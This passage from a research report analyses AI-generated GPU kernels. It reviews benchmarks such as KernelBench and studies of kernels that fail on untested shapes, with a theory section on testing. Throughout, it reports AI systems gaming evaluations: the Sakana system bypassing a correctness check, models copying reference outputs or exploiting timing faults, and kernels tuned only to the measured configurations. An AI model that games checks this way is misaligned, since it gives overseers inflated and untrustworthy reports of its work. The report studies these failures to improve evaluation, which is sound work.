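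so $\text{fast}_0$ is the share of correct kernels and $\text{fast}_1$ the share that are correct and faster than PyTorch.

The five inputs contain different numbers but deliberately have the same dimensions. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's introduction to its benchmark, explains that the project aims to produce specialized kernels cheaply and quickly, so it doesn't require them to work at other shapes. In this report's terms, the domain $D$ contains only inputs of the stated shape, so specializing for that shape is legitimate. The benchmark doesn't test kernels at other shapes.

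The lab's example task adds two arrays of 128 numbers. The AI-written kernel the lab shows reads the length at run time, so it also works for longer arrays, although the task didn't require this. But it never checks that the two arrays are equally long. PyTorch can also add a one-element array to every element of a longer array, and on that input the kernel would read past the end of the shorter one.

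### Specialized, careless or fake

Suppose a kernel adds up each row of a matrix with four columns. The GPU stores the matrix as one list, row after row, and the kernel's code fixes the row length at 4. Someone runs it on a matrix with two rows of six numbers, 1 to 6 and 7 to 12. The sums should be 21 and 57, but the kernel adds the first four numbers in the list, then the next four, and returns 10 and 26 without an error message.

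A check on the number of columns would have prevented this. The table compares the careless kernel with two that have such a check and with a program that exploits the evaluation.

| Program | Four columns | Six columns |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the shape, passes others to PyTorch | Correct | Correct, at PyTorch's speed |
| Checks the shape, stops with an error on others | Correct | Error message |
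| Assumes four columns | Correct | 10 and 26 |
| Exploits the evaluation | Passes, perhaps without computing anything | Anything |

KernelBench would give the first three programs almost the same score, because checking a shape takes very little time. They differ only once $D$ includes other shapes, for example when someone copies the kernel into a real program. The first program then satisfies all three readings of the criterion. The second has no general path, but its user learns about the problem immediately. The first three programs do what the task asked, so it is misleading to call all of these programs reward hacks, as people sometimes do.

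A developer can also state the restriction openly. *KernelArc* (2026) describes an AI agent given eight hours to work on a single multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices, and says that the case was deliberately favorable and the result is specific to that shape. This disclosure is fair to readers of the paper, but it doesn't protect someone who copies the code without reading the paper.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

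In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that translates PyTorch operations into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm this. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had found a fault in the evaluation code and avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article, gives Ha's preliminary new estimate as a speedup of 10% to 100%, or 1.1 to 2 times.

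Sakana has since replaced its announcement with a summary of a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. In it, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the tasks they considered contaminated. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a single 120-fold speedup among 200 tasks adds about 0.6 to the average.

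Some of the faults were in the tasks, so the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't measure the share of kernels that cheated. Lange and colleagues count removing redundant operations as cheating, but it can be correct for every input. For example, the evaluation group METR objected to KernelBench tasks that reduce to constants, such as taking the mean of a softmax. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so the mean of $n$ of them is $1/n$. A kernel that returns $1/n$ without reading the numbers is right for every ordinary input of every length, and programmers would praise a compiler that found the same shortcut. A kernel that returned 0.25 because the stated shape had four entries would be wrong at every other length.

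Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting weights. This catches kernels that are correct in only one configuration. But their system optimized speed for a single configuration, and some of its kernels lost their speed advantage on new shapes.

### Exploits that have nothing to do with shape

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes four common ways models had gained scores without doing the task:

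- Library substitution: the program calls an existing routine instead of a kernel of its own.
- Unused kernels: the program contains a new kernel but gets its answer some other way.
- Borrowed results: the program computes nothing, and the evaluation accepts the reference's output as the program's own.
- Timing faults: the measured time leaves out part of the work.

None of these depends on the shape. For instance, testing more shapes wouldn't expose library substitution, because the library handles them all correctly. A program that calls the library instead satisfies all three readings and breaks only the task's rule that the model must write the kernel.

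The lab recommends comparing each measured time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second at 16-bit precision, so the job needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Any shorter measurement must be wrong. This test catches only extreme cases, since a fake result can easily be slower than the limit. The lab also enlarged many tasks because some had run for only microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel hid differences between good and bad kernels.

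Researchers who train models on kernel tasks need checks that run automatically. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model with the score

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \text{speedup} & \text{if the kernel is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, small models often copied the PyTorch reference. A copy is correct and has a speedup of 1, so it scores 1.3, and a small model that rarely writes a working kernel can hardly do better. A stronger model wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the expensive ones in PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

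That rule makes sense for training, but it seems to penalize a careful fallback. A kernel that passed other shapes to one of those operators would score zero, while one written for the stated shape without checking the input's shape would keep its full score. Baronio and colleagues do warn that their speedups are accurate only for the tested dimensions on their GPUs.

A program can also easily satisfy rules about its text without doing the required computation. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier model, AutoTriton, whose training rewarded code only if it contained the marker that declares a Triton kernel. About 10% of its programs on a set of single-operation tasks were still hacks. Liu and colleagues therefore record which kernels run and reject a program if none do. They also cap the speedup in the reward at 3, so that a faulty timing can't dominate training.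 One program they print has a branch that skips the computation in the mode the evaluation used by default. This is close to a test-keyed branch, although its guard checks a setting instead of an input. Their check confirms that a kernel ran, but not that it would work at another shape.

Like the failure reports, these audits can prove that a fault exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. The 10% figure applies to one model, one group of tasks and one detector, and auditors often start with the results that look suspicious. Comparisons between audits also tend to change several things at once. *KernelBench-Verified* both tightened the correctness checks and let PyTorch use TF32, a faster number format with lower precision. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, partly because the baseline was faster, and none of the seven models tested averaged more than 1 at any level.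 To find out how often optimizing for one shape causes failures at others, researchers have to keep the model and task the same and vary only the shapes the search measures.

### Swapping kernels into a running server

FlashInfer-Bench makes narrow kernels reasonably safe by keeping a table of tested kernels and using the original function as the fallback. It works like the first program in the row-sum table, except that someone other than the kernel's author maintains the guard. Xing and colleagues also define each operation narrowly. A definition fixes some dimensions, such as a layer width of 4,096, and lets others, such as the batch size, vary. Uses that need different behavior get separate definitions. The AI model can write a kernel that handles very few shapes because the system decides where to use it.

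A guard that checks only the shape is sound only if a kernel that was right on the test inputs is right on all other inputs of the same shape. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged fails this condition. Xing and colleagues reduce this risk by storing values from real use when those values affect correctness, and generating random ones otherwise.

They also found that substituting an identical copy of the original kernel added less than 0.8% to the time for a request, so the swap itself barely slowed the server. With 64 requests at once, the original kernel took 0.0112 milliseconds, one by Gemini 2.5 Pro took 0.0160 and one by GPT-5 took 0.0247. Complete requests took 934, 939 and 1,055 milliseconds respectively. Both AI-written kernels were slower than the original in that test, so the original would have stayed in use if the table had included it.

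### From single kernels to whole models

In *FASTKERNELS*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written kernels both individually and in complete models. They compared them with the kernels that production software already uses, which are harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch. In the individual tests, the kernels from four of the five AI agents had average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times, depending on the agent and the kind of task. The researchers then put two sets of each agent's winning kernels into 11 models, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes.

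Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the software that compiles the model, or from crashes on shapes that the kernel test did not include. That test was already much broader than KernelBench's. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million calls from real workloads, with 87,700 distinct cases. They tested up to five cases per operation, usually including the smallest, the largest and the most frequent, for a total of 582, or 0.7% of the distinct cases.

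Other sets of kernels passed every individual test but ruined the model's output without raising an error, which is harder to notice than a crash. One image generator produced only textures. Kernels could also interfere with each other. Of 71 winning kernels for whole layers, 26 became incorrect when the agent had also written the smaller operations inside them.

When a set failed, the researchers removed the faulty kernels and went back to the production versions. This is a fallback too, except that an engineer applies it before deployment and no guard is needed at run time. The speedups of the models that then ran correctly averaged only 0.96 to 1.25 times. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a kernel accounts for a fraction $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

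$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $s = 6.6$, that is 1.2. For language models, the final speeds were within 6% of the production kernels.

The individual tests also ranked the agents wrongly. On single kernels, Claude Code matched or beat KDA, an agent that uses the same Claude model and adds stages of planning and review. But KDA's overall score in full models was three times as high because its kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

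*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found a similar gap with 440 shapes taken from production systems. The best of six coding agents reached only about 10% of the hardware's theoretical speed.

### Repairs that remove the fast path

AI models can also make the opposite mistake and keep only the slow code. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 213 broken CUDA programs to repair. A model could pass the correctness tests by fixing the bug, or by replacing the optimized kernel with a simpler, slower one. The researchers call the second method "repair by degeneration".

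Li and colleagues' benchmark can require a repaired program to reach at least $p$ times the speed of a reference. GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs with no speed requirement and 15.5% at $p = 1.5$. The model could have discarded good code, but some of the references may also have been hard to beat. Li and colleagues therefore looked at repairs that succeeded only after a failed first attempt, and found that about a third ran slower than the reference. This is better evidence that the model discarded good code, but programs that take several attempts are probably harder, so even a good engineer's repairs might be slower on them.

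A correct but slow repair passes under all three readings of the criterion, because its general path works and it has no fast path left to remove. But the user who asked for a working fast kernel still doesn't have one, and the repair still gets full credit on a benchmark with $p = 0$.

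## Controlled experiments: AI-written kernels on shapes the search never measured

An experimenter can choose in advance which inputs a search will measure, then test every kernel the search produces on inputs held back until the end. The most informative experiment of this kind is *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Víctor Gallego, Komorebi AI Technologies, August 2026), which reports the number of failures and the cause of each one.

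### The search and its held-out configuration

Gallego set 22 tasks for kernels in Metal, Apple's language for programming its GPUs. Ten come from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each task has four configurations, which fix parameters such as the size of a grid or the prime number used in modular arithmetic. The search measures all but one of them.

1. A model receives the task description, a working kernel to start from, and an instruction to read every parameter at run time.
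2. It writes a new kernel, and a test program runs that kernel on the three measured configurations.
3. If any output is wrong, the score is 0. Otherwise it is $(f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3}$, where $f_i$ is the kernel's speed on configuration $i$ as a fraction of the hardware's limit.
4. The new kernel replaces the best one so far only if it scores higher.
5. The model sees its results on each measured configuration and tries again, usually for 10 to 15 rounds.
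6. After the last round, the test program runs the best kernel on the held-out configuration.

The prompts explained the score but didn't ask the models to cheat. If a model's last three correct attempts came close to the best score without beating it, the next prompt told it to try something structurally different.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Of their 65 completed runs, 53 were wins, meaning the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 37 of the wins, the kernel was also correct and at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration, while the other 16 failed to transfer.

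| Cause | Wins | Held-out answers | Held-out speed (starting kernel = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned code for measured configurations, neglected code for others | 9 | Correct | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| An error that no measured configuration exposed | 2 | Wrong | – |
| A strategy fitted to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Correct | 0.94 to 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Correct | 1.00 and 1.01 |

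### Tuned branches beside neglected ones

One of the cryptographic tasks comes from sumcheck, a protocol for verifying a large sum without adding it all up. The kernel takes $d$ lists of numbers, extends each pair of entries along a straight line, and multiplies the corresponding values. For example, if $d = 2$ and the pairs are (3, 5) and (2, 6), the lines continue to 7 and 10, and the kernel computes 3 × 2, 5 × 6 and 7 × 10. With $d = 3$, it computes four products of three numbers each, which takes eight multiplications instead of three. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

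Every measured configuration had $d = 2$ and used the same prime. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for $d = 2$, which it described as "the benchmark case". The branch does its three multiplications directly, and a general loop handles every other $d$. The final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting one on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, which had $d = 3$ and a different prime, it ran 0.90 times as fast as the starting one.

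The guard is sound, the fast path actually computes the result, and the loop would also handle $d = 2$ without the branch. The kernel therefore meets the criterion on all three readings, unless the specification $S$ covers speed. It also follows the task's rule against fixing parameters in advance, because it reads $d$ at run time before branching. The branch helps people who need $d = 2$, but that speed didn't require neglecting the other cases, since GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task ran 10.1 times as fast on the measured configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one.

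Gallego ran this search with Opus 4.7 a second time. The model sped up multiplication for the measured prime and left the code for the other prime unchanged. The new kernel had no branch for $d = 2$. The speeds were 5.3 and 0.89, so a different shortcut led to almost the same loss. Gemini's kernel had a similar fault.

The largest slowdown was in a three-dimensional Fourier transform that Gallego (2026) had described a few months earlier in *Metal-Sci*. To transform a cube of side $N$, the kernel performs many one-dimensional transforms of length $N$ along each axis. The search measured $N = 32$, 64 and 128. GPT-5.5 wrote a fast routine for each of these lengths. For every other length, it used the textbook definition, which sums $N$ terms per output. At the held-out length of 256, this fallback needed 256 multiplications per output, while the starting kernel used a fast algorithm with $\log_2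 256 = 8$ stages, so the fallback did about 32 times as much arithmetic. The new kernel ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting one on the measured sizes but 0.23 times as fast at 256, where it took more than four times as long as the starting kernel.

This fallback gave the right answer, as did the general code in all nine kernels of this type. Eight of the nine were slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. All nine would pass a test that checks only correctness, even one that included the held-out configuration.

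GPT-5.5 could have avoided the loss by keeping the starting kernel as the fallback, as FlashInfer-Bench does. Its kernel would then have run about as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. Gallego would still have counted it as a failure to transfer, because a win has to be at least 5% faster there too. This rule resembles SPEC's requirement that a speedup extend beyond the benchmark, and it is stricter than necessary for a user who only wants a safe replacement. Of the 16 failures, 12 were slower or wrong on the held-out configuration, and the other four were roughly as fast as before.

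### A slowdown with no branch

Another cryptographic task multiplies binary numbers without carrying. Under this rule 3 × 3 is 5, because adding binary 11 and 110 without carrying gives 101. Opus 4.7 rewrote the multiplication routine so that each GPU thread kept a small table of partial results. In the measured mode, the compiled code contains three copies of the routine per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel.

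The held-out mode uses larger numbers and needs 15 copies. The tables no longer fit in the processor's registers, so the threads had to use slower memory. The kernel's answers were still correct, but it ran at 0.34 times the starting speed. This mode never appeared in the model's reasoning in ten rounds.

The formula for $P$ doesn't describe this fault, because the model added no guard to inspect and no fast path to delete. Gallego recommends searching kernels for comparisons with configuration values as a quick first check. That check would find the branch for $d = 2$ in the sumcheck kernel, but finding this fault takes a held-out run that measures speed.

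### Wrong answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the kernel that ran 36.5 times as fast on the measured configurations and failed on the held-out one. The held-out configuration used a different prime, and the kernel had a complete branch for it, but one constant was wrong.

The constant lets the program replace a division with a multiplication. To find the remainder when 20 is divided by 7, a program can multiply 20 by 0.142, round 2.84 down to 2, and subtract 2 × 7 to get 6. If the constant were 0.151, the program would get 3.02, round down to 3, and return −1. That constant would still give the right remainder for 8. Gemini's constant was too large by five in about nine billion. GPT-5.5's kernel had the right constant in the same place, and ran 46.0 times as fast on the measured configurations and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one.

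The other wrong kernel draws random samples from a distribution with $d$ dimensions. The search measured $d = 8$, 16 and 32. Opus 4.7 wrote a version for each and sent every other value to the version for 32. At the held-out value of 24, the kernel processed 32 entries where the data had only 24, and the spread of its samples was far from correct. The last branch looks like a general path but works only for $d = 32$, so this kernel arguably fails even the existence reading.

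Gemini and GPT-5.5 did better on this task. Gemini included code that works for any $d$. GPT-5.5 wrote separate versions for $d = 8$, 16, 24 and 32 and added a general fallback. Both kernels were correct at $d = 24$ and more than 17 times as fast as the starting kernel. However, the held-out test didn't check GPT-5.5's fallback, because $d = 24$ had its own branch and the fallback never ran.

### Strategies fitted to the data

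In one task, the kernel sorts points into buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly, while the held-out data sent about 38% of them to a single bucket. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one worker, so the whole run waited for the worker with the crowded bucket, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus 4.7's kernel also relied on an even spread, giving each bucket a short list and using a slow fallback when a list overflowed. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counted as a transfer.

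A kernel can also win while getting worse on some of the measured configurations. In a simulation of magnetic spins on a grid, Opus 4.7's final kernel had an average speedup of 1.13 but ran at only 0.96 times the starting speed on the two larger measured grids. Its speedup on the smallest grid must therefore have been about 1.57, since

$$(1.57 \times 0.96 \times 0.96)^{1/3} \approx 1.13.$$

The two remaining failures are harmless. Both kernels were real improvements, but on the held-out configuration the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit.

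### Listing every allowed value

A branch for each value can also be good engineering. If a parameter has only three allowed values, three good branches cover the whole domain $D$, so together they are the general path. In one hash-function task, a parameter could be 2, 3 or 4, and the search measured only 3. Opus 4.7 wrote tuned code for all three values, and its kernel was 6% faster than the starting one at 4. GPT-5.5 tuned only the code for 3, and its kernel was 8% slower at 4.

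Gallego also found that three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels contained a branch for it, and all four passed the held-out test. One description, for example, listed the modulus as 3329 or 8380417, and GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each. Gallego treats these passes as evidence that the models copied from the description, not that their kernels generalize. That is a fair criticism of the test but a harsh judgment of the kernels, because a careful programmer might well write fast code for both values if a specification allows two.

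To test the effect of the disclosures, Gallego repeated the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out details removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine kernels had a branch for the held-out configuration. None of those four branches appeared when the details were removed. In one of the edited runs, GPT-5.5 did write a branch for the held-out hash width, a standard size that a model can guess, but it tuned its code for every width. Gallego also proves a related theorem about guessable configurations.

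When the details were removed, the pass rate rose from seven of nine to eight of nine. Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's result on the task with two moduli, where the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68, and concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure. This is weak evidence, because two other models improved on the same task. Opus 4.7 went from wrong answers to a speedup of 2.29, and Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17. Each combination was run only once, so all three changes could be chance. The disappearance of the branches is more convincing, because a model is unlikely to guess an unusual set of parameters.

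### How far to trust the count

These results all come from one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and mostly from one run for each task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%, but several wins come from the same task, so they aren't quite independent. When Gallego repeated the search for multiplication without carrying, none of the ten new kernels was faster than the starting one, so there was no win to test.

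Small losses of speed may be measurement noise. In two of Gallego's searches on a heat-flow task, no model's kernel beat the starting one, so the final and starting kernels were the same program. The held-out ratios should therefore have been 1, but they measured 0.86 and 0.82. Noise of that size is too small to explain ratios as low as 0.23 and 0.34, but it could explain the 0.94 and 0.97 found among the scientific tasks. The cryptographic results seem more reliable, since repeated measurements of three of those tasks varied by less than 1%.

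An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI auditor, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Most disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a slight loss on a new grid size was overfitting or noise.

### AgentKernelArena

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 196 tasks, using an AMD GPU. In most tasks, the agent improves an existing kernel, written either in Triton or in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In 24 tasks, it writes a HIP kernel from scratch to match a PyTorch program. The agents could see several shapes for each task, whereas in KernelBench they see only one.

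A language model then generated eight new configurations per task. These included prime dimensions such as 37 and 4,003, very long and narrow matrices, and sizes exactly at the edge of a block. Younesian and colleagues ran both the original code and the agent's kernel on them and calculated

$$P(\text{agent's kernel is correct} \mid \text{original code is correct}).$$

The ranges below cover eight combinations of agent and model.

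| Kind of task | Tasks | Correctness retained on new configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | 93.6–100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from scratch | 24 | 59.7–90.3% |

Agents that started from scratch often built in limits taken from the shapes they could see. One such kernel, for a neural network layer, was 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch, but it allowed for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when given 64. This is like the row-sum kernel that checks the shape but has no fallback. Other failures were silent, such as an improved Triton kernel whose outputs were off by as much as 4.70 at one new shape.

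The from-scratch tasks use the same 24 operations as the HIP improvement tasks, so starting from a working kernel probably helps. But the measure exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it leaves out cases where the original code fails, and an existing HIP kernel is more likely than PyTorch to fail on an awkward shape.

Kernels that stayed correct mostly stayed fast. For Triton, the average speedup changed by less than 10% in every combination, and some groups of HIP kernels had a larger speedup on the new shapes. The tuned branches in *Gaming Without an Attacker* behaved quite differently. One likely reason is that many of Gallego's held-out configurations changed a parameter that was constant during the search, such as $d$ or the prime, while the agents here had already worked with several shapes.

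### Faster kernels that didn't speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by the team behind *SpecBench*, reports a much higher rate. Its agents optimized kernels for 43 KernelBench tasks in runs of 100 steps and were scored on the isolated kernel's speed. The researchers then put each kernel into a program that trains a whole neural network. They counted an optimization as a reward hack if the kernel ran faster alone but training failed or was no faster. By this definition, 73.8% of the optimizations were hacks.

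That label is too broad for many of these cases. As in *FASTKERNELS*, a much faster kernel may barely speed up the whole program. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster. Measurement noise can hide a gain that small, and the real improvement then counts as a hack. Other kernels may have failed because training needs features that a speed test of the kernel alone doesn't exercise.

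As the search went from 10 steps to 100, the gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. Having the agents periodically review their own work for signs of hacking lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two versions of the review, but slightly more or less frequent reviews didn't help.

The rate also depends on the agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the same design with only 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate was 55% (21 cases) for an early agent and 32% (12 cases) for a successor that an automated search produced by rewriting the early agent.

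### Why the three rates are not comparable

| Study | What changes after the search | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaming Without an Attacker* | A parameter, a size or the kind of data | Wrong, or less than 5% faster than the starting kernel | 30% of wins |
| Younesian and colleagues | Mainly the shape | Wrong or crashes where the original works | 10–40% from scratch, under 10% for improved kernels |
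| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | The kernel runs inside a training program | Training fails or is no faster | 73.8% of optimizations |

The definition of failure alone makes a large difference to the rate. Only two of Gallego's 53 wins gave wrong answers, so the rate would be 4% instead of 30% if failure meant wrong output, as it does for Younesian and colleagues. It would be about 25% if failure meant being wrong or no faster than before, as in the workshop paper.

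## Theory: what tests and scores can show about the path they do not run

The experiments exposed faults by running kernels on configurations that the search hadn't measured. But any practical test leaves out some inputs, and a few mathematical results describe how much a passing score shows about the untested ones. Each result depends on how the tester chose the tests and on whether the program's author learned anything from them.

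### A wrong program that passes every test

For any correct program $h$ and any finite set of tests that leaves out at least one valid input, a second program can match $h$ on every test and be wrong on every other valid input. Its guard checks whether the input is one of the tests. If it is, the program runs $h$, and otherwise it returns something wrong. A grader who sees only the test outputs can't tell the two programs apart. Adding tests doesn't solve the problem unless they cover every valid input, because the same construction works for the larger set.

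The argument fails if the tests cover every valid input, but this is rarely practical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all $2^{54}$ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing every value of a single 32-bit input is manageable today. According to a comment in the Oil Shell source code, testing every 32-bit floating-point number took 12 minutes. At that speed, testing a function with two such inputs would take about 98,000 years.

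The argument also fails if the tester knows enough about which programs are possible. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set $S$. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of $S$. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) makes a looser assumption, that a competent programmer's code is either correct or close to a correct program. The tester then needs only enough tests to rule out the nearby alternatives. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, such as the one in program D's trial division, but much less so for the three stored answers in front of that division, which the programmer added deliberately.

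Dijkstra concluded that a tester has to look inside the program. That can work for a particular program, but no procedure works for all of them. Suppose someone had a procedure that could examine any fallback and decide whether it counts primes correctly. They could use it as follows:

1. Take any program $Q$ and any input for it.
2. Write a fallback that first runs $Q$ on that input, ignores the result, and then counts primes with a correct sieve.
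3. Ask the procedure whether this fallback is correct. It is correct exactly when $Q$ eventually stops.

The procedure would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or none have.

The whole-program and removal readings both depend on what a program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can apply either to every program. The existence reading depends on what a piece of code is meant for, which is outside the theorem's scope but still can't be determined by running the code.

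The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes returns no answer, or proofs about individual programs, such as those that Ye and colleagues' agents write.

Researchers also looked for a general rule for when a set of tests is good enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes two properties that such a rule was supposed to have. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set the rule accepts passes all of them, and valid if, for every error, some accepted set reveals it. If a rule had both properties, passing a single accepted set would prove a program correct, since any error would make the program fail some accepted set and therefore all of them. But no computable rule has both, and researchers turned to practical approximations, such as running every branch at least once.

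### The chance that random tests miss an error

Tests can still show that errors are probably rare. Suppose a program is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, and a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from the same distribution. Each test misses the error with probability $1-e$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-e)^N.$$

| Share of inputs with wrong answers | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
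|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| One value of a 32-bit input | 99.999998% | 99.99998% | 99.98% |

To have a 95% chance of catching the error, the tester needs about $3/e$ random tests, where $e$ is the fraction of inputs the program gets wrong. That is 300 tests if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, but 12.9 billion if it fails on only one value of a 32-bit input. Testing each of the 4.3 billion values once would take fewer tests and would certainly catch the error, because random draws repeat some values and miss others.

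A broken fallback behind a narrow guard is therefore easy to catch. For $n$ below 10,000, program D is right only for 0 to 4 and the three inputs whose answers it stores, so a single random test exposes it with probability 99.92%. A narrow wrong branch in front of a correct fallback is hard to catch with random inputs.

The formula assumes that the tester recognizes a wrong answer, that the program doesn't change in response to the tests, and that $e$ describes the inputs that matter. The last assumption is easy to violate. If a tester tried Claude Sonnet 4.5's three-index guard only on random lists, $e$ would be tiny, but that value would be useless to someone whose lists are nearly contiguous.

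### Choosing inputs from the code's own branches

A tester who can read the guard doesn't have to wait for a lucky input. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), describe a tool that chooses inputs from the conditions in the code. A random 32-bit number has one chance in $2^{32}$ of passing the check `x == 10`, but with their tool the chance is effectively one half. It would work on program C like this:

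1. The tool runs the program on a random input, say $n = 48{,}213$, and records the condition that sent it to the sieve, $n \neq 1000$.
2. It reverses the condition and solves for $n$, which gives 1000.
3. It runs the program again with $n = 1000$, and this time the special branch runs.

The advantage over random testing grows when an error needs several conditions at once. Godefroid and colleagues tested an air-conditioning controller that fails only if it receives message 3 and then message 0. Random 32-bit messages would produce that pair once in $2^{64}$ attempts. Their tool found the pair on the seventh run, in less than a second.

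Even when a test reaches a branch, the tester still needs to know the right answer for that input. One input per branch may also be too few. With the mistaken guard $n \geq 1000$, the tool might well try only $n = 1000$ and miss the error.

The tool must also be able to solve the conditions. The version in the 2005 paper can solve linear conditions on whole numbers and otherwise uses the values from the current run. A guard that compares a hash of the input with stored hashes would probably defeat it, and the stored-output compiler in *SpecBench* looked up its test inputs by their hashes.

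Analyzing the code takes time, too. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) shows that random testing does better on average if each systematic test takes more than a certain multiple of the time a random one takes. The two methods also support different conclusions. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes tests that look for failures from tests that build confidence, and the difference depends on how the tester distributes the inputs. Inputs solved from branches are good for finding a fault, but if they all pass, the tester can't count them toward $N$ in $(1-e)^N$, because they weren't drawn at random from real use.

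### How far a search can inflate a score

All of this assumes that the author finished the program before the tester drew the inputs. A search instead settles on a program after the inputs are drawn, using each score to decide what to try next. Alongside its experiments, *Gaming Without an Attacker* gives bounds on how misleading the final score can be in that case.

In the model behind the bounds, an evaluator draws $N$ configurations independently from some distribution and keeps them as a fixed pool. A program earns a score on each configuration, and the scores span a range of width $B$. The measured score $\hat{J}$ is the average over the pool, and the true score $J$ is the expected score on a new configuration from the same distribution. During the search, the evaluator returns $k$ bits of feedback in total. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least $1-\beta$ that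 no program the search tries has a measured score more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

above its true score. The proof has three steps:

1. **Count the programs the search could reach.** Fix any random choices the search makes. Its first program then can't depend on the pool. With one bit of feedback per round, there are two possible second programs, four possible third ones, and so on. Ten rounds allow 1,023 programs, or 1,024 with the starting one. In general there are at most $2^{k+1}$.
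2. **Bound the error for each one.** This list of programs exists before the evaluator draws the pool, so each program on it is like a program finished in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent scores can stray. The chance that one program's measured score is too high by more than $r$ is at most $\exp(-2Nr^2/B^2)$, which equals $\beta/2^{k+1}$ for the $r$ above.
3. **Add up the chances.** With at most $2^{k+1}$ programs, the chance that any of them is off by more than $r$ is at most $\beta$. Whatever the search does, its programs are on the list.

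This argument predates AI search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies the same count, at most $2^k$ possible histories for $k$ bits, to analysts who repeatedly reuse one dataset. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a leaderboard designed to stay accurate when competitors submit repeatedly. *VERSE* (2026) applies a similar bound to agents that improve their own supporting software, and points out that the bound doesn't depend on the size of what the agent writes.

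Gallego works through an example with ten rounds, three configurations and $\beta = 0.05$. The first row below adds a single program that its author finished before seeing any score.

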